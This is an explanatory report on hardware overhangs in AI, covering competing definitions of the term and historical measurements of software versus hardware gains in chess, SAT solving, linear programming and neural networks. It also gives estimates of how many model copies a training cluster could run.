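# Hardware overhangs in AI: how much more capability existing computers could yield

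## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang exists when existing computers could support far more AI capability than current software gets from them. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an example. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) estimates that training it took about 500 GPU-years, the work of 500 specialised chips running for a year. About a dozen such chips can hold the finished model and write text with it.

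So when training ends, nearly all of that hardware becomes available, and its owner can run more copies of the model or give one copy more computing power. Forecasters care about this because hardware and software change at different speeds. A chip factory takes years to build, while a new program can spread to every suitable machine in days. If the machines already exist, better software could improve AI systems much faster than making more chips could. People disagree about how much capability existing hardware could add and whether the gain would come all at once. The disagreement is harder to follow because people use the term "hardware overhang" for several different things.

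### Parameters, operations and chips

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that a computer multiplies with numbers that represent the text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the computer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Inference means using the trained model to produce one token after another, without changing its parameters.

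Training and inference are both measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. By a standard approximation, inference takes two FLOP per parameter for every token, and training takes six because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing one token takes 2 × 175 billion, or 350 billion FLOP, so training took as much arithmetic as writing about 900 billion tokens would.

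Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of this work, because they can carry out thousands of multiplications at the same time. A cluster is a large number of GPUs connected by a fast network and working on one job. When GPT-3 was developed, the usual GPU was Nvidia's V100. Jones assumed that a V100 performs 30 trillion operations a second, not counting its special units for multiplying matrices. At that rate, a single V100 would need about 330 years to train GPT-3. This is somewhat below his figure of 500 GPU-years, which follows from a cost estimate of $5 million and a price of $10,000 per chip, but the two are close enough for the purposes of this report.

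Inference has a different limit: memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from memory to its arithmetic units. GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a V100 holds at most 32, so the model needs at least eleven chips. To write one token, those chips must move every parameter from memory to their arithmetic units. At about 900 gigabytes a second per V100, this takes eleven chips about 35 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take them about a quarter of a millisecond if each ran at its peak of 125 trillion operations a second. With one person using the model, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

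Operators get around this by serving many people together. Once a parameter has reached the arithmetic units, the chip can apply it to dozens of requests in little more time than it needs for one. This raises throughput, the total number of tokens per second, but it can also increase latency, the time each person waits. It also makes the word "copy" somewhat ambiguous, because a hundred copies of a model on one machine usually share a single set of parameters in memory, and only the stream of text is separate for each. A cluster can run more copies if each runs more slowly, so there is no single number of copies it can run.

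### Early and late singularities

The term grew out of an argument about when human-level AI would arrive. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that several well-known AI researchers had made in some form. Its first premise is that processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap within a few decades. Its second is that programmers will write the software for human-level AI within about twenty years of that point. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

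Critics mostly attacked the second step, and Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman asked what would follow if the critics were right and software was the slow part. Sandberg summarized their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress had to wait for rare insights and for experiments that researchers must finish before planning the next ones. Ten thousand people working for one year would therefore probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten years.

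If hardware is the bottleneck, somebody builds human-level AI about as soon as the largest affordable machine can run it. The AI needs that whole machine, so there is little capacity left for a second one, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving for years after it is powerful enough for human-level AI, while nobody knows how to build the AI. Once somebody works that out, the surplus hardware, which Sandberg called a "hardware overhang", lets developers immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster or bigger versions. A singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) would therefore be gradual if it came early and sharp if it came late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for one that was late and smooth.

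Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term "computing overhang" for the same situation in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models the growth of an AI's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it divided by how strongly the problem resists that effort, which he calls recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he thinks recalcitrance might be low for hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying machines. *Superintelligence 27*, the guide to a later chapter, adds that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion. The forecasting group AI Impacts later wrote the narrowest definition. Its *Hardware overhang* defines the term as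 a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

An early objection was that if hardware is cheap and helps, a project should already be using a lot of it by the time it reaches human level. The reading-group guide called the alternative surprising, since developers would be expected to exhaust every such source of improvement along the way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay of December 2018, argues more bluntly that Bostrom's overhang amounts to assuming that researchers would "leave money on the table" for long stretches of development. A participant in the reading group replied that the right algorithm might not work at all until suddenly it does, but conceded that the sudden jump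 would then need explaining.

### Jones's alarm over GPT-3

In 2020, Jones worried about a different kind of overhang, in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. GPT-3 persuaded him that the world was probably in one. The model had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. A large company could therefore afford a billion-dollar project at a hundred times GPT-3's scale, and he expected such projects within months.

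Jones also considered what might stop them. The first such project would have enough chips, since GPT-3 had taken the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, but several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply. Data looked sufficient too. A model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and he estimated that the world's books alone contain more than that. Running a model of that size would cost about $2 a page. He was less sure about networking, because connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500. He was also unsure whether scaling laws, the measured patterns in how models improve with more computation, would continue to hold. The researchers who measured them expected them to break down at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days (a petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second),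 and GPT-3 had already used about 3,600.

Nine months later Jones called his own post "shrill" and admitted that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still thought AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but convincing the people who held the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he expected. His forecast could be wrong even if his hardware arithmetic was right, because this kind of spare capacity leads to larger models only when somebody decides to pay for them.

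### Three senses of one term

By this point the term had three senses. In the copies sense, there is an overhang if the hardware to run many copies of a powerful model already exists when the model first does. AI Impacts means this, and Sandberg mainly meant it too. In the scale-up sense, there is an overhang if developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger, as Jones feared they would. In the efficiency sense, there is an overhang if better software would get much more from the same hardware.

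People often conflate these senses. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion took place, defines a computing overhang as a situation where new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before, which is the efficiency sense. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. But within a few lines of the definition, the wiki also discusses AI systems copied onto countless computers. Other writers discuss the efficiency idea without using the word "overhang". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for instance, considers whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

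A hypothetical case shows that an overhang can exist in one sense but not another. A company rents every suitable chip in the world and spends six months training one model. There is no overhang in the scale-up sense, because no chips are left to make the run larger. Once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the model, so there is a large overhang in the copies sense. Whether there is one in the efficiency sense depends on whether a better algorithm would have produced an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, which nobody can determine by examining the hardware. If the model instead needed the entire cluster to answer a single question, there would be no copies overhang, but the other two answers would stay the same.

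Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), concluded that people should avoid the term or define it whenever they use it, after some friends gave him different answers about what it meant. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered this concept useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, one could train human-level AI on very little hardware. For forecasting, he thought the relevant quantities were how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted, not the world's total stock. If there had to be one official definition, he would pick something like the scale-up sense.

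Some of the people who replied wanted to keep the word. One thought the supposedly useless version made sense as the probability that researchers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI on a much smaller budget than the largest runs to date. The commenter granted that this is fuzzy, since nobody knows how long the insights will take. Another listed half a dozen uses, among them whether a couple of hackers in a garage could make a breakthrough, and whether controls on chips would change the course of research. Stein-Perlman would presumably see this variety of uses as the problem. One commenter objected that the scale-up definition leaves out Bostrom's subject, which was what happens after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. This commenter proposed separate terms for overhangs before and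 after AGI. When asked what the later gap was between, the commenter replaced a definition based on computation with one based on how much intelligence a fixed amount of computation yields.

That exchange supports the diagnosis fairly well. The remedy is less convincing, because a single definition based on scale-up would leave no word for the hardware that becomes available when a training run ends. Writers can keep all three senses with little effort by saying which one they mean each time.

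### The neural net overhang

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, gave the copies sense of overhang its strongest form in 2020. He used "neural net overhang" to mean that creating a powerful neural network costs millions of times more than running it. The ratio depends on how much output counts as one run. On Jones's figures, a dollar buys about 500 pages of GPT-3's output, so the $5 million spent on training would pay for 2.5 billion pages. "Millions" is right if one run produces a few hundred pages. It does not mean that millions of copies can run at the same time on the training cluster, because training is spread over months, while a reader wants a page in seconds.

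Even so, the ratio undermines the 2010 argument. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that AI has a single hardware requirement, and in their hardware-limited case the first human-level system fills the largest machine its makers can afford. But a neural network needs much more hardware for training than for running. Developers can spend everything they have on the training run and still finish with far more hardware than one copy needs. Human-level AI that arrived early would then come with an overhang too. Gwern noted that this applies only to neural networks and similar systems. If a system learns as it runs, with no sharp line between training and running, the gap shrinks or vanishes.

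Someone had told him that the high cost of training was reassuring, because a model that is so expensive to train cannot quickly retrain itself into something better. Gwern answered that it would not have to. As soon as training is over, he claimed, the developers get a whole series of gains:

- They can run thousands of copies in parallel on the same hardware.
- They can spend that hardware on tree search instead, in which a program examines many possible continuations before choosing one. For a system like AlphaGo, the Go program from the laboratory DeepMind, he estimated a gain of several hundred Elo points. (Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.)
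- They can adapt the model to related domains with orders of magnitude less training than a fresh start would take. GPT-3 can pick up some tasks from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters at all.
- They can distil it, training a small "student" model on its outputs. The student is often as little as a hundredth of the original in size, computation or delay, though the ratio varies widely with the task and with how much loss of quality is acceptable.
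- They can plug it into other systems, so that a game-playing agent, say, starts out with a ready-made representation of text or images.
- They can train the next model from scratch more cheaply, thanks to what they learned from the first.
- They can use the finished model as a baseline, removing parts one at a time to find out which ones matter, and engineer a much more efficient design.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. The Elo figure is Gwern's own estimate. For the successor that takes less compute to train, he cited OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, recalling from memory, with a question mark, that its second training from scratch took about a fifth of the compute. The gains also arrive at different times, since extra copies and search are available on the first day, while distillation needs a further round of training and a successor needs a whole new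 run. One also cannot multiply the gains together to get a total. Search and extra copies compete for the same spare chips, and a student model that needs a hundredth of the compute allows a hundred times as many copies only if it can still do the job.

The verb "to fix" is also ambiguous when applied to a model's design. Fixing a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and operations, can mean correcting it so that the same chips yield more. A commenter on Jones's essay gave the example of XLNet, an older language model that carries information over from one stretch of text to the next. In one informal benchmark, XLNet with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as a version of GPT-3 with 5 billion. That single result is weak evidence, but a gain of that kind would need no new hardware.

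Fixing an architecture can also mean freezing it. If the designers commit to leaving it unchanged, programmers can tune each step to a particular chip, and chip designers can leave out circuits that the model never uses. These gains come from the commitment, so a mediocre architecture can benefit as much as a good one. But correcting an architecture conflicts with freezing it. Every correction throws away some of the tuning, and a chip built around a frozen design loses much of its value when somebody finds a better one.

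## How much did better software gain on the same machines in the past?

Nobody can measure today's efficiency overhang directly, because that would require testing programs that don't exist yet. Past overhangs are easier to measure. If a program from 2020 plays better chess on a 1995 computer than any program of 1995 did, then the computers of 1995 had unused capacity. The opposite pairing, an old program on a new computer, shows what faster chips would have achieved without better software. Researchers have tried one or both pairings in several fields.

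### Chess

Chess is a good test case because programs and people have decades of ratings on a common scale. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how small a machine could have played at that level with modern software.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that judge positions without a neural network. The program examines many positions that could follow from the current one, so he could imitate a slower computer by letting it examine fewer. He ran 10,000 games between Stockfish, slowed-down versions of it and a series of older programs to give each slowed version an Elo rating. He then converted each version's speed into millions of instructions per second and matched it to the year when ordinary computers reached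 that speed.

At 2019 computer speeds, the chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating dropped to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's, when it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million instructions per second. On this estimate, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated the maximum overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

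A year later, Hippke revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using direct measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old processors instead of inferring it from their general speed. He started from a rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved the number of positions. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the fourth by 35, but the last three lowered it by between 200 and 335 each. This moved the hardware on which Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, which Hippke thought was closer to reality. The gap was still about ten years, because the PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006. AI Impacts gives the same year, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851.

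Even the revised date is uncertain. One of the processors on Hippke's list is a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that examines 6,200 positions a second. In 22.5 seconds, the time per move that his ratings assume, it would examine about 140,000 positions, which corresponds to nearly 3,000 Elo in his results. Hippke warned that the speeds he matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. An unmodified Stockfish also wastes some of an old processor's capacity, but his first experiment may have given it more memory than a very old machine had.

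In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't show how much worse Rebel was. He therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster over the same period. With eight times the computation, the 2013 version gained 189 rating points. The gap between the versions was 379 points in an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences. From this Hippke attributed 30–50% of the progress to hardware and 50–70% to software, though he had tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

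That split probably understates software's contribution. If the ratings compare the two versions on equal machines, software produced the whole gap, and the 189 points from faster chips are in addition to it. Software's share would then be about two-thirds or more.

### Better software or better-adapted software?

The 2021 experiments were a response to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of them. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third is easy to mistake for the first. A technique that helps only when a program can examine millions of positions per move would have been useless in 1995, but it would look like a software improvement in a comparison at modern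 speeds.

He proposed two matches to separate them. The first runs the old program on hardware from its own day and measures how little computation the new program needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on its own hardware and measures how much computation the old program needs to catch up. The first match shows how much the new software would have helped at the time, while the second also includes the software's adaptation to newer hardware. The first matters more for a hardware overhang, because the question is what better software could do with existing machines.

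In chess, whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the level of play. Hippke's graphs compare Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship, with Stockfish 8. With Stockfish 8, a team could have won in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware provides well over a thousand times as much computation for the same money, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But software mattered far more for reaching the level of 2015, because the old programs could hardly get there on any amount of hardware.

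Faster hardware also helped developers improve the software. Stockfish's developers test a change by running thousands of fast games, and programmers in 1994 could not have run nearly as many. Christiano wanted to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if making them had taken more computation than the old program's developers had available. Showing that a 1990s computer could run a program of Kasparov's strength therefore does not show that anybody with 1990s computers could have written it.

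Neural networks make this problem worse. One commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that the recent improvement in Go programs came mostly from hardware that made neural networks practical, and that the search methods used with them were old. In Hippke's first experiment, the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on an old processor, and some old machines may not run it at all. A new method can therefore leave much of the existing hardware unused.

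*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes more of the progress to hardware, finding that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It also finds that steady gains in these fields required exponential growth in computing power. The low end of the range is close to Hippke's upper figure for hardware, while the high end would leave software a minor role.

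### Logic solvers

The most complete comparison comes from the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT solver receives a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, among other things. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both old and new solvers on both an old and a new computer.

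The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had Intel Xeon processors and dated from 2019. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The problems came from an existing collection that was hard enough to challenge modern solvers without being hopeless for the old ones. On average, the three solvers in each group solved this many:

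| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer solved more problems than old software on the new one, 94 to 80. But when a problem counts as solved if at least one program in a group solved it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues found no clear winner, but concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware.

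Faster hardware alone added 27 problems and better software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. Much of what the new solvers can do therefore depends on having a new computer. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new machine but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Christiano wanted to separate out this adaptation of software to newer hardware, and its effect here is large.

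The result also depends on which old solvers the comparison starts from. Around the late 1990s, solvers began to learn from conflicts. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it records the cause as a new rule so that it avoids the same dead end later. All three solvers in the old group already did this. The researchers also tried SATO, an older design, which solved 15 problems on the 1999 computer and only 19 on the 2019 one. Each of the three new solvers solved at least four times as many on the 1999 computer. If the old group had consisted of solvers like SATO, better software would have clearly made more difference than better hardware.

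### Linear programming

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US President on research in information technology, describes a 43-million-fold speed-up in production planning that the LessWrong wiki uses as its example of a computing overhang. The report cites Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, who observed that a planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. The model was solved with linear programming, a method for choosing quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to get the best total within a list of limits. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and the remaining factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

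The 82-year figure seems to come from a test that Bixby (2015) describes in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The test used a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On one Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of the commercial program CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to account for the slower processors of 1988, gives almost exactly 82 years. The software speedup was measured on the same machine, but the factor of 1,000 for hardware is an estimate.

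All three versions used the same basic method, the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. Programmers made it tens of thousands of times faster on this model by implementing it better.

One model is weak evidence about software in general. Speed-ups vary enormously from problem to problem, and people tend to repeat the striking ones. This model's size probably also favours the newer program, as in the second of Christiano's matches. A planner in 1988 would not have tried to solve a problem with 1.6 million variables, so the old code was working far outside its normal range.

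Bixby also reports a broader test on 1,852 real problems from industry and research. These were mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Between the 1991 and 2007 versions, CPLEX became about 29,500 times faster on the same hardware. Further improvements in its competitor Gurobi brought the total speedup to 1.1 million times by 2015. Bixby calculates that 2015 software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a 2015 computer.

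That is much better evidence than a single model, but Bixby ran Gurobi and had a commercial interest in showing progress. He also removed 559 easy problems from the set. However, the time limit of 30,000 seconds understates the gain, because it hides how slow the oldest versions were. Progress was also uneven across the field, and Bixby reports little improvement in linear programming itself after 2004. *Scaling up linear programming with PDLP* (Lu and Applegate, 2024) describes a newer solver for very large problems that uses a different class of method, so that lull may not have reflected a limit on further progress.

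### Ordinary code

Some speed-ups involve no mathematical discovery. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that as chips stop shrinking, computers can still become faster through better software, algorithms and hardware design. Its example is multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers, which takes about 137 billion operations. According to PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law*, a program in Python, a language that favours ease of writing over speed, took seven hours and used 0.0006% of the computer's peak performance. The same calculation in Java ran 10.8 times faster.

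Charles Leiserson also uses the exercise in his course at MIT, with somewhat different timings. In *Algorithm Engineering*, Gu traces those timings to a dissertation by Tao Schardl, one of Leiserson's co-authors. Each row below shows a change to the program, run on the same computer.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous row | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | under 0.001% |
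| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Work divided among processor cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Automatic vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Hand-chosen vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Python is slow because the computer interprets each step while the program runs. Java reduces that overhead, and C removes it by translating the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops makes the program read numbers in the order memory stores them, so the processor spends less time waiting. Splitting the matrices into blocks also reduces waiting, because a small block fits into the fast memory beside the processor, and the processor can use it many times before fetching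 another. Vector instructions carry out the same operation on several numbers at once.

The total gain is a factor of about 53,000, but it is a poor guide to what AI developers could still save. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says of a similar comparison that the results are exaggerated because Python is completely unsuited to this task. Serious users call a ready-made library for this calculation, and Intel's took 0.41 seconds in the same test. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and their developers already use such libraries. A program running at 42% of peak speed can get at most 2.4 times faster, unless somebody finds a way to do fewer operations. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* itself predicts that the gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and suffer from diminishing returns.

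### Neural networks

The usual approach for neural networks is to fix a level of performance and measure the computation needed to train a model to that level. Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks and counted the passes through the training images each one needed to match that score. They multiplied that count by the number of images and the operations per image to get the total computation.

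By 2019 a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient. Most of EfficientNet's advantage came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass also took half as many operations. Hernandez and Brown credit several causes, including sparser connections, better ways of keeping the numbers inside a network in a workable range, and an automated search for good designs.

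The figure of 44 is sensitive to details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Adjusting the newer networks' learning rate more smoothly often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Because the figure counts only operations, it leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. It also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, since nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to do as well. The researchers think this last omission is the most important and that 44 probably understates overall progress.

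Elsewhere they found faster improvement. In machine translation the computation needed to match a 2014 system fell by a factor of 61 in three years. OpenAI's second training of its Dota 2 program took a fifth of the computation of the first, which agrees with the figure that Gwern had recalled from memory. They looked at inference only briefly, but there an 18-fold gain in five years at AlexNet's level suggests that running costs fell at about the same rate as training costs. A fall of that kind also increases the number of copies that the same hardware can run. (Language models have their own measured trends, which belong with the discussion of architectures and training recipes.)

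Successive versions of DeepMind's Go program needed less hardware to play once trained. According to DeepMind, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 played on 176 GPUs, and the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 used 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used four TPUs in a single machine and won all 100 of its games against the Lee Sedol version. Better chips account for part of the drop from 176 GPUs to four TPUs, but the move from 48 TPUs to four cut the number of chips 12-fold while the program became much stronger. AlphaGo Zero combined AlphaGo's two networks into one and no longer played out random games to judge a position. It also needed a large training run of its own, so the owners of the earlier version could not have achieved this reduction just by editing their program.

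### How people chose these cases

Most of these examples are well known because the gains were large. Hernandez and Brown discuss a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation, integer programming and SAT. She advised readers to treat the estimates as optimistic. Problems that are improving quickly attract attention, problems with good measures of progress may improve faster than others, and the people who publish the figures may want them to look good. Hernandez and Brown's own tasks had all received heavy investment, and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been great.

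A commenter on Christiano's proposal thought chess was unrepresentative for a different reason. A field has decades of comparable ratings only if it improves slowly and is never solved completely. For some problems, programmers found a good method in the early days of computing, and nearly all later gains came from hardware. For others, a single paper cut the computation by many orders of magnitude. Neither kind of problem produces a long series of ratings, so we can learn little from chess about how common they are.

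The selection of cases is less of a worry when judging how long the gains took. The chess overhang was about ten years, the solvers in the SAT experiment were up to 23 years apart, and AlexNet's 44-fold gain took seven years. AlphaGo's gain took less than two, but it was the work of one well-funded laboratory on one game. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in ratings between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and only one, in 2008, worth at least four. In Bixby's record, Gurobi's 39-fold improvement between 2009 and 2015 also came gradually, over six releases that were each 1.3 to 2.4 times faster than the one before. The software developed over the 24 years from 1991 would have made a 1991 computer a million times faster at these problems.

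## How many copies of a model can its training hardware run?

An overhang in the copies sense is easier to estimate than one in the efficiency sense, because the number of copies can be roughly calculated from how the developers trained the model.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. With the number of operations used for training, the model could therefore generate about 6ND ÷ 2N, or 3D, tokens. The number of parameters cancels out because a model ten times larger needs ten times as many operations both to generate a token and to train on the same text. The same holds for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, because both formulas then count only the parameters in use.

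Dividing the number of tokens by the length of the training run in seconds, and then by the number of tokens each copy generates per second, gives the number of copies. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, the chips could run about 116,000 copies.

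The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training. During training the whole text already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens at once. A model that is writing has to finish each token before it starts the next. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that writing uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed. If the training run used 40% of peak speed, the count would fall by a factor of 1.3 to 8. A factor of five would leave about 23,000 copies.

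Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, got a much larger number for GPT-4, 300,000 copies. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares several such estimates, sets out his steps. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. He put the model's size at about 500 billion parameters, using a rule of thumb about how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Each token then takes 10¹² operations, so the hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second, or 10 a second for each copy. If each copy instead generates 50 tokens a second and the hardware is a fifth as efficient, the same calculation gives 12,000 copies.

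Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, because he assumed that each model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. The parameters cancel out, so all of the growth comes from the extra data, and only if training runs don't get longer.

A company may also own more chips than it used for the training run. If it trained on a tenth of them, it could run ten times as many copies by using them all. *Counting AGIs* cites an Epoch AI finding that the best division of chips between training and inference is close to half and half. With that division, using all the chips would double the number of copies, but the company would have to stop training its next model.

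### Memory and batching

Serving many requests together, which engineers call batching, raises the number of copies the hardware can run. At its peak, a V100 chip from the GPT-3 example can perform about 139 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. The chip would therefore need a batch of about 140 requests before arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters.

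Each copy also needs memory for the text it is processing. For every token, a language model computes two lists of numbers at each layer, called a key and a value. It needs these lists to process later tokens, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each list contains 12,288 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.7 gigabytes for the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could handle at once.

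The eleven V100s that hold GPT-3's parameters have only 2 gigabytes to spare, too little for the cache of even one full-length text. Twenty-two V100s would have room for 36, far short of 140. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chips read per copy, because each copy has its own. With 36 full-length texts, the chips read about as much cache as parameters for every token they write.

Newer models store less per token, but they process much longer texts. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which are models that do programming tasks by writing code, running tools and reading the results. A session lasts up to 200 turns, and the model reads about 27,000 tokens per request on average and 131,000 at most. The test keeps adding agents until the system can no longer serve them at a set speed.

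The number of agents each chip can run varies widely. Nvidia reports that, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second, each of its recent GB300 chips can run 57.5 agents and each of its older H200s can run 1.4. The comparison probably favors the GB300, since Nvidia tuned the software for it, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that a better setup might improve its result. Even so, an older cluster may be able to do little with long tasks. On these figures, 24,000 H200s would run about 34,000 agents, while the same number of GB300s would run about 1.4 million.

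Agents mostly read text they have already read. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Processing these tokens takes much less computation than processing new ones, but they still take up memory. Token counts can therefore overstate how much computation agents need, without showing how much memory they use.

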